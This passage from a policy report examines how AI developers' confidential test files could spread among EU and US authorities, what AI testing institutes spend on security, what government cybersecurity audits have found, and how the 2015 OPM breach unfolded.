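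The main reply to the argument is that the Act leaves supervision of model developers mostly to the EU rather than to national regulators. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and the omnibus also moved supervision of most of the developers' own products to the Commission's AI Office. When a national authority asks the Office to look into one of these products, the Office must keep the authority informed without disclosing confidential information. On this view, most of the 2,000 authorities will never see a frontier developer's files.

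That is probably right for now, but the European Union left several ways for the files to travel:

- A national authority that is investigating a high-risk system can obtain information about the underlying model through the AI Office, as in the example.
- When outside experts help the Office monitor a product, it must share the resulting information with the "relevant" national authorities. The omnibus doesn't explain which ones are relevant or how much they should receive.
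- The Office must forward reports of serious incidents to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. For many American companies that is likely to be Ireland, which has spread the work over 15 existing bodies.
- The Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, and the inspectors might keep copies.
- Some of a developer's own products stay under national supervision, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

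Since the omnibus, fundamental-rights bodies must request documents through the market surveillance authority, which can check whether they need the documents. But the authority must provide what they need without undue delay, and request it from the company if necessary.

The risk therefore depends more on how many authorities receive copies than on how many authorities there are. The most worrying way for copies to spread is the duty to share what outside experts find, because it applies even when no one asks. The AI Office could meet this duty without adding to the authorities that hold copies by letting national officials read such files on its own system.

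### How American law compares

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 78 for AI, so general secrecy laws apply. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job. That is harsher on individuals than anything in the AI Act, but it targets employees who disclose secrets and does little when hackers steal them from an agency. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although they can ask a court to block a planned release. After a theft, a company could try a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the government could reply that its choice of security measures was discretionary and therefore exempt under that act.

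The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from companies. This exemption would usually cover a developer's documents at CAISI. It covers CAISI's own test results less clearly because the agency produced them, though CAISI could still withhold parts that reveal what the developer supplied. A similar EU law gives the public access to EU institutions' documents, except where disclosure would harm commercial interests and no overriding public interest justifies it.

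California's approach is closer to the European one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. As enacted, the law exempts these filings from the state's public records act. It also requires the office to protect the reports on internal use from unauthorised access and to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

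The need-to-know rule is more precise than anything in Article 78, although SB 53 doesn't define good security either. Copies can spread in California too, because the office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. The main difference is that California collects summaries, which would tell a thief less than the full 40-page report in the European example. But even a summary could reveal that a company was already using a dangerous model unknown to outsiders.

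## Budgets, staff and buildings at AI testing institutes

Guarding a developer's files takes money, skilled people and suitable rooms, and some testing institutes have far more of these than others.

### Budgets and headcounts

Britain's AISI has a much larger budget than the other established institute. DSIT (2025), the science department that ran it at the time, budgeted £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. If AISI spent that evenly over the last three years of DSIT's five-year budget, it would have £100 million a year. The institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's July annual report (2026).

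Congress gave CAISI $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for more. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News left out the loan when it reported that AISI had about eight times CAISI's money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* included it and put the figure at almost six times.

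For fiscal 2027, which began in October, NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027* requested $27 million from Congress for CAISI, up from a base of $11 million. A House bill would give it $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. IFP, which campaigns for a bigger CAISI, estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million and the full list of tasks at least $84 million a year.

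Published counts of CAISI's staff vary widely. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* put the number at fewer than 200, but NIST's request lists 93 posts for all of its AI work. Press estimates from the spring put CAISI's staff at about 30, which is consistent with Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times as many.

| Body | Latest budget | Staff |
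|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million planned for 2026/27; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026) |
| CAISI | $10 million for fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | About 30 (spring 2026) |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | 36 in the unit that evaluates models (July 2026) |
| Germany's institute | Legal form not settled | Starts with existing staff of two agencies |

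Developers rarely publish what they spend on security, but Anthropic wrote in its 2024 safety policy that meeting its ASL-3 standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. The same proportion of CAISI's staff would be two or three people. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a security team of about 100, more than three times CAISI's entire staff. So an institute this small that wanted to hold model weights could not secure them by spending the same share of its budget as a developer does.

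### Costs that stay the same at any size

Some security costs are nearly the same for thirty people as for three thousand. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock to watch for intruders takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works perhaps 1,750 of them after leave and training. A sealed room needs the same walls and alarm whether two testers use it or twenty. Someone has to check every software update and carry it in to computers with no outside connection. The price of an independent attack test depends mostly on how complicated the network is. The cost of vetting is only partly fixed, since each check costs money, but even an institute that hires two people a year needs someone to run the process.

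The estimate below compares an institute that holds model weights and pays for all its own security with one that only logs in to developers' servers and shares its parent organization's monitoring. The staff cost of $350,000 per person for salary and overheads is IFP's figure for a technical employee at CAISI. All the other prices are invented.

| Yearly cost | Holds weights, pays for everything | Logs in remotely, shares monitoring |
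|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock monitoring | $1.75 million (five analysts) | $0.3 million (shared service) |
| Engineers for accounts and isolated computers | $0.7 million (two) | $0.35 million (one) |
| Officer for vetting and the sealed room | $0.35 million | Parent's staff |
| Sealed room, $3 million over ten years | $0.3 million | None |
| Isolated computers, $1.5 million over three years | $0.5 million | None |
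| Independent attack tests, $200,000 each | $0.4 million (two) | $0.2 million (one) |
| **Total** | **$4 million** | **$0.85 million** |
| Share of a $10 million budget | 40% | 9% |
| Share of $15 million | 27% | 6% |
| Share of $27 million | 15% | 3% |
| Share of $80 million, about AISI's size | 5% | 1% |

At CAISI's size, $4 million is the cost of eleven evaluators. AISI could pay it and barely notice.

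The total could easily be wrong by half. IFP's rate already includes NIST's general overheads, which pay for some guards and computer support, so the estimate may count those twice. If the eight security staff each earned $143,913, the salary NIST plans for most of its new specialists, plus the same overheads, the total would fall to about $3.3 million, or 22% of $15 million. But one analyst per shift is little protection against a foreign intelligence service, and adding a second would raise the total to $5.75 million, or 38%. Computers that can run a frontier model might also cost much more than $1.5 million.

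Neither American cost estimate has a visible line for security. IFP's summary adds up staff, computing power, contracts and a 10% allowance for other overheads. NIST's request lists 34 new posts at CAISI, including two specialists in offensive hacking and three in IT, but no job title refers to defending CAISI's own systems. The IT specialists may do some of that work, and NIST's central security staff presumably do more. The only performance measure attached to the extra money is the number of published test reports, which could give managers a reason to hire another evaluator before a night security analyst. CAISI would publish eight reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

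### Pay, vetting and temporary staff

The best-paid of the 34 new posts would pay $169,279. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and IFP argues that NIST must use its special authorities to pay senior researchers more than that. Developers also pay in shares. Collin Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country to run CAISI in April 2026, but the White House forced Burns out after four days, which may deter future candidates. Developers hire security engineers too, so an institute that struggles to hire testers will probably also struggle to hire security staff.

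Kratsios wants specialists to come to government for limited "tours of duty". That makes hiring easier, but vetting uses up much of a short stay. If a tour lasted two years and a clearance took eight months (both figures are invented), the newcomer could do classified work for 16 months. An institute can assign people to unclassified tests while they wait, but at CAISI those tests may well involve models with their safeguards removed. The staff with the lightest vetting would then be handling some of the most dangerous material.

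Britain also relies on temporary staff. DSIT has brought in outside experts through an exchange programme, and its annual report lists a shortage of digital skills among the department's principal risks. For CAISI, IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies and through a federal scheme for temporary assignments. It also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships. Each arrangement adds people whose main employer is elsewhere. A borrowed academic may still read email on a university laptop, and a fellow whose salary comes partly from industry raises the question of who sees the results.

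Contractors, the largest outside group in NIST's plans, would receive about $5.1 million of the $16 million increase it wants for CAISI, the same amount as pay and benefits for the new staff. CAISI has to check the security of every contractor that keeps test material on its own computers, which also takes staff time.

Staff who move between developers and institutes bring knowledge that the government could not get otherwise. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Someone with that background can spot a weak safeguard much faster than a career official. But a developer might hesitate to show its defences to a rival's former employee, since the developer has no say in where that person works next. Waiting periods before testers join a developer would help, though they would make the jobs even harder to fill.

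A minister confirmed that AISI would move from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Staff who change departments often change networks and accounts, and someone has to close their old accounts.

### Buildings and rooms for classified tests

Classified testing needs a sealed room of the kind described in Intelligence Community Directive 705, computers cut off from outside networks, and staff with security clearances to run both. NIST would find it hard to add such rooms. Its 2027 budget request would cut spending on safety, maintenance and major repairs across its buildings by nearly a third, from $128 million to $87.8 million. The requested increase for CAISI includes $1.8 million for equipment but nothing for land or structures. Money for a new secure room would have to come from the shrinking repairs budget or from another agency.

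CAISI may not need to build its own facility for classified tests. Its agreements allow such tests, so it can run them in a room that the Defense Department or a national laboratory already operates. That saves construction costs, but CAISI's testers would depend on the host for entry, computer time and storage of results.

### The cuts at CISA

CAISI belongs to a civilian department, and CISA helps protect civilian departments by watching their networks for intrusions, ordering them to fix dangerous flaws and helping them after a break-in. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 people.

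The president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting up to $707 million more from CISA, along with up to 766 posts. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) cautioned that Congress would probably change the plan substantially. Axios called the 766 posts another quarter of the staff, which implies a total of about 3,000. If a third of that number have already left, many of the posts may be empty, and the cut would mainly make the earlier losses permanent. CISA's acting director told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, which would replace about a third of those who left.

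The White House budget office argues that the cut returns CISA to its core mission and ends work the office regards as censorship. But the losses are large enough that they have probably also reached the teams that help agencies after a break-in, and former officials told Axios they worry that CISA is now poorly placed to respond. CAISI would therefore probably wait longer for help if it discovered an intruder.

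NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, which writes the federal security baselines, would fare better, with its budget falling from $88 million to $85 million and no posts lost.

### Borrowing security from a larger agency

Small institutes don't have to buy all this themselves. NIST already pays into a Commerce Department fund for shared services, and its 2027 costs include an extra $551,000 for cybersecurity through that fund. The EU's AI Office can use the Commission's networks and call on CERT-EU. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity authority, will be one of the German institute's two parent organizations. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. CAISI can turn to the agencies in its TRAINS taskforce.

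An institute can cut costs by using another agency's security resources. In the estimate above, sharing the monitoring alone would reduce the $4 million to $2.55 million, and using another agency's room and computers would save a further $0.8 million. A large agency's analysts have also seen far more real attacks than an institute's own staff would.

How much independence an institute loses by borrowing from a host depends on what it borrows. A shared monitoring service records who logged in and when, but doesn't need to open the files. If the institute borrows rooms, the host controls who may enter them. If it runs its tests on the host's computers, the host's administrators can usually read the questions, the results and the model's answers unless the institute keeps the encryption keys, and hackers who break into the host also break into the institute.

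Using the NSA's computers would be the hardest case. If CAISI ran its tests on them, its results would be a weaker check on the NSA director's decisions about which models to designate. The NSA also wants models for its own use, so a developer willing to send CAISI a hacking model for testing might refuse if the NSA could use that copy against foreign networks. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts have already said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI.

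A national laboratory has less of a stake in test results than a spy agency. Transformer's sources said that some members of Congress had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State department. Energy runs the national laboratories and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The laboratories also test models as members of the TRAINS taskforce, but they don't decide which models to designate. On security grounds alone, Energy is probably the best of the three departments for tests that need custody of a model.

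CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how easily a small unit can come under someone else's direction. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. If the officials' files go with them, the White House will also hold developers' secrets.

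An institute can limit the damage by agreeing terms with the host before it moves anything. It could keep its own encryption keys, get copies of the host's access logs and bar the host from using a developer's model for anything except the test. An institute with a secure budget and a legal mandate can get such terms more easily. CAISI has neither a secure budget nor a legal mandate. Congress has not written its duties into law, and NIST's director is standing in as its head.

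## What audits find when they inspect government cybersecurity

CAISI probably depends on NIST and the Commerce Department for most of its security, and auditors have inspected the department's defences for years. Their reports are the best public evidence of whether a government body applies the required controls.

### How the inspections work

Large US agencies have an Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog independent of the agency's managers. FISMA requires the inspector general, or an outside auditor, to review the agency's information security every year. The reviewers all use the questions in the *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, and CIGIE, the joint council of inspectors general.

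The reviewers grade functions such as protecting data and detecting intruders on a five-step maturity scale:

1. Ad hoc: staff improvise.
2. Defined: the agency has written policies but doesn't apply them consistently.
3. Consistently implemented: it applies them but doesn't measure how well they work.
4. Managed and measurable: it measures the results and acts on them.
5. Optimized: it keeps improving its controls as threats change.

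An agency must reach level 4 to count as effective, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* (2026). An agency that applies every policy faithfully but collects no data on the results could still fail, so "not effective" can describe an agency with decent defences. Level 2 is harder to excuse, because it means that the rules are written down but not consistently followed.

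The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, usually examines one problem across many agencies. It makes recommendations, which agencies can ignore, and keeps each one open until it has confirmed what the agency did.

### Ratings across the US government

Inspectors general rated the information security programmes of 15 of 23 large civilian agencies not effective in fiscal 2022, down from 18 the year before, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Among agencies of all sizes, by contrast, the share with effective programmes stayed at about 60% throughout the period covered by CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). Large agencies therefore probably do worse than small ones, perhaps because they have more old systems and more semi-independent bureaus.

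In newer ratings of single agencies, the health department failed for the sixth year running in fiscal 2025. It includes the National Institutes of Health, a founding member of CAISI's testing taskforce. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was rated effective, and EPA OIG gave it level 4 on 19 of 25 measures, but the same review found weaknesses in managing suppliers and in preventing data loss, such as the theft of files.

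In November 2026 GAO reported on "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks users and devices at each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Bracken (2026) reports in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that only five large agencies had fully followed the federal guidance: the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. Most large agencies had complete plans, so the usual problem was carrying them out.

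Many agencies also lack a full list of what is on their networks. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that two years after the first deadline, only seven of 22 agencies had fully met the rules on listing networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment. An agency without such a list will struggle to notice a device that an intruder has added.

By December 2022, agencies had not carried out 190 of the 335 public recommendations GAO had made on cybersecurity strategy since 2010, according to SecurityWeek's *Majority of GAO's Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies*. In January 2026 the State Department, which members of Congress have discussed as a possible new home for CAISI, had 95 open recommendations on computing and cybersecurity, according to GAO (2026). An agency may have acted on a recommendation that is still open, since GAO may not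 have checked yet.

### The Commerce Department and NIST

Commerce is one of the weaker departments. Commerce Department OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) ranks cybersecurity as the department's biggest management challenge and gives these maturity levels:

| Function | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify: know the risks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
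| Protect: apply safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Detect: find attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Respond: contain them | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Recover: restore systems | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The Commerce Department never reached level 4 maturity in any function, and two functions declined after 2022. The inspector general attributed this to bureaus largely not putting the controls in place on the department's hundreds of systems. FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* (2022) reported that overall maturity had already gone more than five years without progress.

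Staff shortages make improvement harder. Officials in the chief information officer's office told the auditors that they had 35% fewer people than they should have. In March 2026, Commerce Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) still did not rate the programme effective overall. It also found that the scheme through which outside researchers report flaws in the department's public systems left out some systems reachable from the internet, and that the department sometimes missed its own deadlines for fixing the reported flaws.

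GAO's November report led to 40 recommendations, all still open at the start of December. At least four are for Commerce, according to GAO's *Information Security*. GAO wants the department to document how far its most valuable and highest-impact systems have moved towards zero trust and who is responsible for the work. Commerce's plan also falls short of the migration steps that its own agency, NIST, wrote.

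Commerce Department OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management* found that NIST did not consistently control and test changes to the system behind the department's security monitoring. A careless change could stop the department from detecting an attack on any of its bureaus, though the auditors considered the system relatively secure. ExecutiveGov reported that a 2026 audit also found NIST had managed its public database of software flaws badly and could not clear a growing backlog. The database's problems are little evidence of how well NIST protects its own secrets, but they are a warning for anyone who wants a government body to process large numbers of vulnerability reports quickly.

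These findings are about the department and NIST, and CAISI's security could be better or worse than either's. The Commerce Department OIG's *FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists a department-wide security review and several smaller projects, but none on CAISI.

### Auditors who act as hackers

A simulated attack tests defences more directly than a questionnaire does. Commerce Department OIG's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack by the inspector general's staff on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. BIS may well hold AI developers' documents, since Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The testers began inside three BIS networks, as a dishonest employee or a hacker who had already broken in would, and copied the methods of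 advanced attackers.

On one network, BIS did not notice the testers' activity, even when they tried to set off alarms. The machines the testers checked had no intrusion detection software. BIS's security plan listed this software as supplied by the department, but the list of shared controls excluded it.

On the other two networks, BIS took about nine days to discover the attack, and did so only after the testers took an action they expected to trigger an alert. Nine days is nearly a third of the 30-day window for testing an unreleased model, and a real spy would have had no reason to reveal the attack at that point. BIS's response was also incomplete. Staff disabled the account the testers were using but not the administrator account linked to it, and they blocked one of the testers' internet addresses on one network but not on the others.

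The testers sent more than 100,000 fake personal and business records out of the networks, by email and other routes. BIS discovered this four days later, while analysing the incident. At 100 bytes each, the records would total about 10 MB. That is far smaller than a model's weights, but about as much text as 80 forty-page reports on how AI testers got round a model's safeguards.

BIS also had hundreds of accounts with default or weak passwords, and users had improperly stored some classified login details. Its staff gave the testers a widely reused administrator password without checking that they were entitled to it. BIS accepted all 13 of the inspector general's recommendations.

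The missing detection software is the most important finding for CAISI, because staff at an institute that relies on its parent department for monitoring may wrongly assume that the monitoring is being done. CAISI could check this with little effort by asking the department for a list of the controls it supplies and testing a few of them.

The BIS testers started on the inside, so their results don't show how hard it would be to get in. A 2023 CISA exercise, described publicly the following year, gives some idea. Its testers posed as a foreign state's hackers and targeted an unnamed federal civilian agency. They got in through a server that lacked an available security update and, separately, through phishing emails. They then stayed inside undetected for about five months. They also used the agency's trusted connections to reach another organisation, a risk for any institute that shares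 systems with other members of a taskforce.

CISA chose the agency, and one exercise cannot show how common such failures are. But the two tests found similar weaknesses at different agencies, in spotting intruders already inside and working out how far they had got.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain moved away from self-assessment in 2023 with a scheme called GovAssure. Departments choose their critical systems and assess them against a National Cyber Security Centre framework, and independent assessors then check the results.

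The main findings come from *Government cyber resilience*, a January 2025 report by the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. Assessors had examined 58 critical systems and found several basic controls at low levels of maturity, including monitoring and plans for responding to attacks. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, which are hard to maintain or secure, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. In 2023/24, one in three cybersecurity posts was either vacant or filled by temporary staff. These figures cover the whole government, so they don't measure the security of DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time.

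In January 2026 the government responded with a Government Cyber Action Plan, worth more than £210 million, and a new central unit to lead the work. It also admitted that it would miss its target of making every government organisation resilient to known forms of attack by 2030.

The EU's equivalent is an older audit from 2022, in which the European Court of Auditors concluded that EU institutions were not as well prepared as the threats required. Significant incidents had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. Preparedness varied widely, and a weak institution could expose others because their networks were connected. The auditors recommended binding common rules, which the institutions now have in Regulation 2023/2841. Only a new audit could establish whether they follow those rules in practice. The AI Office did not exist in 2022, so the audit is best read as describing the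 networks the office would later join.

### How much weight the audits can bear

A yearly audit can establish whether an agency has the required controls and whether they work on the systems tested. According to Commerce Department OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 FISMA Compliance Audit* (2025), the auditors examine a "representative subset" of systems. Suppose a department has 300 systems and its auditors test ten at random (both numbers are invented). Any given CAISI system then has a one in 30 chance of being tested. If six of the 300 have a serious hole, the auditors have about an 81% chance of testing none of them. Such a sample is useful for judging the department's general security practices, but it can easily miss the one system that a patient attacker would find.

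Auditors also need cooperation. GAO spent 18 months examining the data access of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage at all, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). The four included the weather agency NOAA, which is part of Commerce, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a regulator that holds companies' confidential filings. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concluded that Congress and the public had no assurance that systems and data at several agencies had been safe. That conclusion rests on missing evidence, and GAO did not establish that anyone had taken anything.

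Some audit results never become public. In January 2026 the inspector general finished a review of how another Commerce bureau, the International Trade Administration, detects and handles attacks. The department asserted that the report was too sensitive to release, according to Commerce Department OIG's *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration’s Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026). Of the State Department's 95 open recommendations, 71 are also sensitive. Withholding such details makes sense, but the public record probably understates the problems as a result. Even less is public about the NSA. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, its 2024 report on security metrics, excluded the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, from its analysis of performance data because the department's data were classified.

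An agency with a perfect maturity score could still be vulnerable to a determined state, because the scale measures how well the agency runs its controls, and those controls may be too weak to stop such an attacker. For example, the department's standard made hunting for hidden intruders optional, so BIS could reasonably have skipped it. A failing score is more informative, because a department that doesn't consistently apply ordinary controls is unlikely to manage the much stricter ones that RAND recommends for model weights.

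The audits are fairly strong evidence that the Commerce Department's unclassified systems are not secure enough for frontier AI secrets, but much weaker evidence that its security is worse than AI developers', because nobody publishes comparable audits of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers do commission private security audits, but customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the reports. If inspectors spent nine days inside a developer's network, they might find forgotten accounts and missing software there too.

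Developers could fix part of this imbalance themselves. Their agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so they could ask for a simulated attack on the systems that will hold their material, with the results shared in confidence. CAISI could ask the same of them. If one outside team attacked both under the same rules, each side would learn how its defences compare with the other's, which neither can learn from the published ratings.

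## The 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management

Auditors seldom get to record how a capable attacker exploits the weaknesses they find. The best-documented case is the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. Its inspector general had reported problems for years before hackers spent eleven months inside its network and took files on about 22 million people. Most of the theft happened in 2014, but the public did not learn of it until 2015.

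### What OPM held

OPM kept the career records of federal employees and ran the background investigations that most agencies used to decide who got a security clearance. Applicants for sensitive posts filled in a 127-page form. According to OPM (2015), the investigation files covered people's homes, schools and jobs, their relatives and acquaintances, and their health, criminal and financial history. Some also held fingerprints and interview notes. Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, reported that the files often recorded drug use, gambling debts and mental health consultations.

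The agency spent only $7 million a year on cybersecurity from fiscal 2013 to 2015, according to budget tables in the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). That was about 33 cents a year for each person whose investigation data the hackers stole. In 2015 the agency's spending was the lowest among the 24 agencies listed, below even the Small Business Administration's $10 million.

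### Two intruders

Hackers had access to OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), but investigators found the evidence only in 2015. On 20 March 2014 the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that someone was copying data out of the network. OPM chose to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls X1, to learn what X1 wanted. While OPM watched, X1 took documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness told the committee that some of the documents might have contained account and machine names.

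By late May, X1 had installed software that records keystrokes on several database administrators' computers. OPM expelled X1 on 27 May in an operation it called the "Big Bang", and believed the network was clean.

A second intruder, X2, logged in on 7 May with the OPM credentials of someone at KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that carried out background investigations, then installed malware and a back door. In June X2 reached the servers that supported the investigations. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) dates the first theft of investigation files to 3 July, eight weeks after the login. If OPM had found X2 in June, it would probably have prevented the theft.

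The copying continued into August 2014. In October X2 moved to an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM's personnel records, and copied the records on 15 December. X2 took fingerprint data around 26 March 2015.

After the press reported on X1 in July 2014, OPM acknowledged a break-in but said that no personal information had left the network. X2 was copying the investigation files that same month.

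On 15 April 2015 a contractor on OPM's security team noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name. X2 had been inside OPM's network for 343 days. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the discovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) partly credited Einstein, the Department of Homeland Security's intrusion detection system. The committee's Democrats, in *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), credited OPM's own new tools and pointed out that the intelligence agencies had not detected the hackers either.

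### What the hackers took

| Material | People | When hackers took it | When OPM told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigations | 21.5 million | July–August 2014 | 9 July 2015 |
| Personnel records | 4.2 million | 15 December 2014 | 4 June 2015 |
| Fingerprints | 5.6 million of the 21.5 million | From about 26 March 2015 | 9 July 2015, as 1.1 million |

The 21.5 million were 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners. The usual total for both thefts is 22.1 million people, so about 3.6 million were in both sets.

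In September, five months after discovering X2, OPM (2015) raised its fingerprint count fivefold because officials had found archived records they had not analysed before. The agency will never have a full list of what it lost. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the committee's finding that OPM had logged too little network activity for anyone to be certain which documents the hackers copied.

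### Why the files were worth more together

A background investigation file could help a spy blackmail or recruit the person it described, and a nearly complete set could also expose people who were not in it. The CIA ran its own background checks, so a supposed State Department employee with no file at OPM might well be a CIA officer. Krebs on Security, citing The Washington Post, reported that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy for this reason.

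That inference depends on having the whole collection. Suppose an embassy has 100 staff, five of them CIA officers (both numbers are invented). A thief with every OPM file finds five names missing, and all five are officers. A thief with a random half of the files finds about 52 names missing, and each has less than a 10% chance of being an officer's. Half the collection is worth much less than half as much to a thief trying to identify officers. The OPM breach is a real case of the aggregation risk described earlier.

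The government can't undo the loss. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government can issue a new Social Security number but not new fingerprints. People also can't change who their relatives are or what illnesses they have had. OPM wrote in 2015 that the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited but could change as technology evolved.

Victims received protection against identity theft, first for three years and then, by act of Congress, for ten. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OPM breach victims could get identity protection for life*, reported in August that the protection was due to end on 30 September 2026 and that lawmakers wanted to make it permanent. The protection helps against fraud, but fraud was probably not the purpose of the theft. By July 2015 nobody had found genuine OPM data for sale in criminal markets, and some observers took that as a sign of espionage.

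The hackers may also have been able to change records. A source in the intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether they could have granted clearances to their own recruits. The Congressional Research Service knew of no evidence that anyone had altered a file, but the logs were so poor that this is only mildly reassuring.

### The warnings and the missing controls

Michael Esser, who ran audits for OPM's inspector general, told Congress in June 2015 that some of the problems went back to fiscal 2007. *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015) reports that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were operating in fiscal 2014 without authorisation, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run. Two of the 11 belonged to the office that handled background investigations, and more than 65% of the systems OPM ran itself depended on another two.

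The inspector general had recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM shut down none of them. Its reluctance is understandable, because a shutdown could have held up security clearances across the government. After the breach, however, OPM took its online system for investigation forms out of service.

The auditors also found that OPM had no accurate central list of its servers and databases, and that its main tool for spotting attacks received data from only 80% of major systems. The White House had ordered smart-card login on all federal systems by the start of fiscal 2012. By the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of the 47 major applications did.

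OPM began requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins only in early 2015. The committee concluded that this requirement would have prevented X2's continued access. It would probably have had to be in place before 7 May 2014, because X2 left a back door on arrival. Encryption might not have helped, although many lawmakers thought it was the obvious missing control. According to PBS, Andy Ozment of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that attackers with valid credentials could have read encrypted data anyway.

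The inspector general rated OPM's management of security a "material weakness", the most serious grade, every year from 2007 to 2013. In fiscal 2014 he reduced this to the less serious "significant deficiency", because OPM had centralised the work and opened a round-the-clock monitoring centre. X2 copied the investigation files in the same fiscal year. The improvements came too late and covered too little of the network to catch an intruder with a working login.

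The committee's Republican majority found that the breach was preventable, that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated advice, and that they had misled the public and made false statements to Congress. The Democrats thought this was unfair to the chief information officer, Donna Seymour, and put more weight on the weak security requirements in government contracts. Both explanations fit the facts, since X2 got in with stolen KeyPoint credentials and was able to stay because of gaps in OPM's own security.

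### Attribution and aftermath

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in June 2015 and said American spies would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. China called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". Federal News Network reported that the committee's majority attributed the first intrusion to a hacking group known as Axiom and the second to one known as Deep Panda. The majority relied on the malware and on similarities to earlier attacks that others had publicly linked to the same groups. Such evidence can identify a group fairly well but is weaker proof of who gave the orders.

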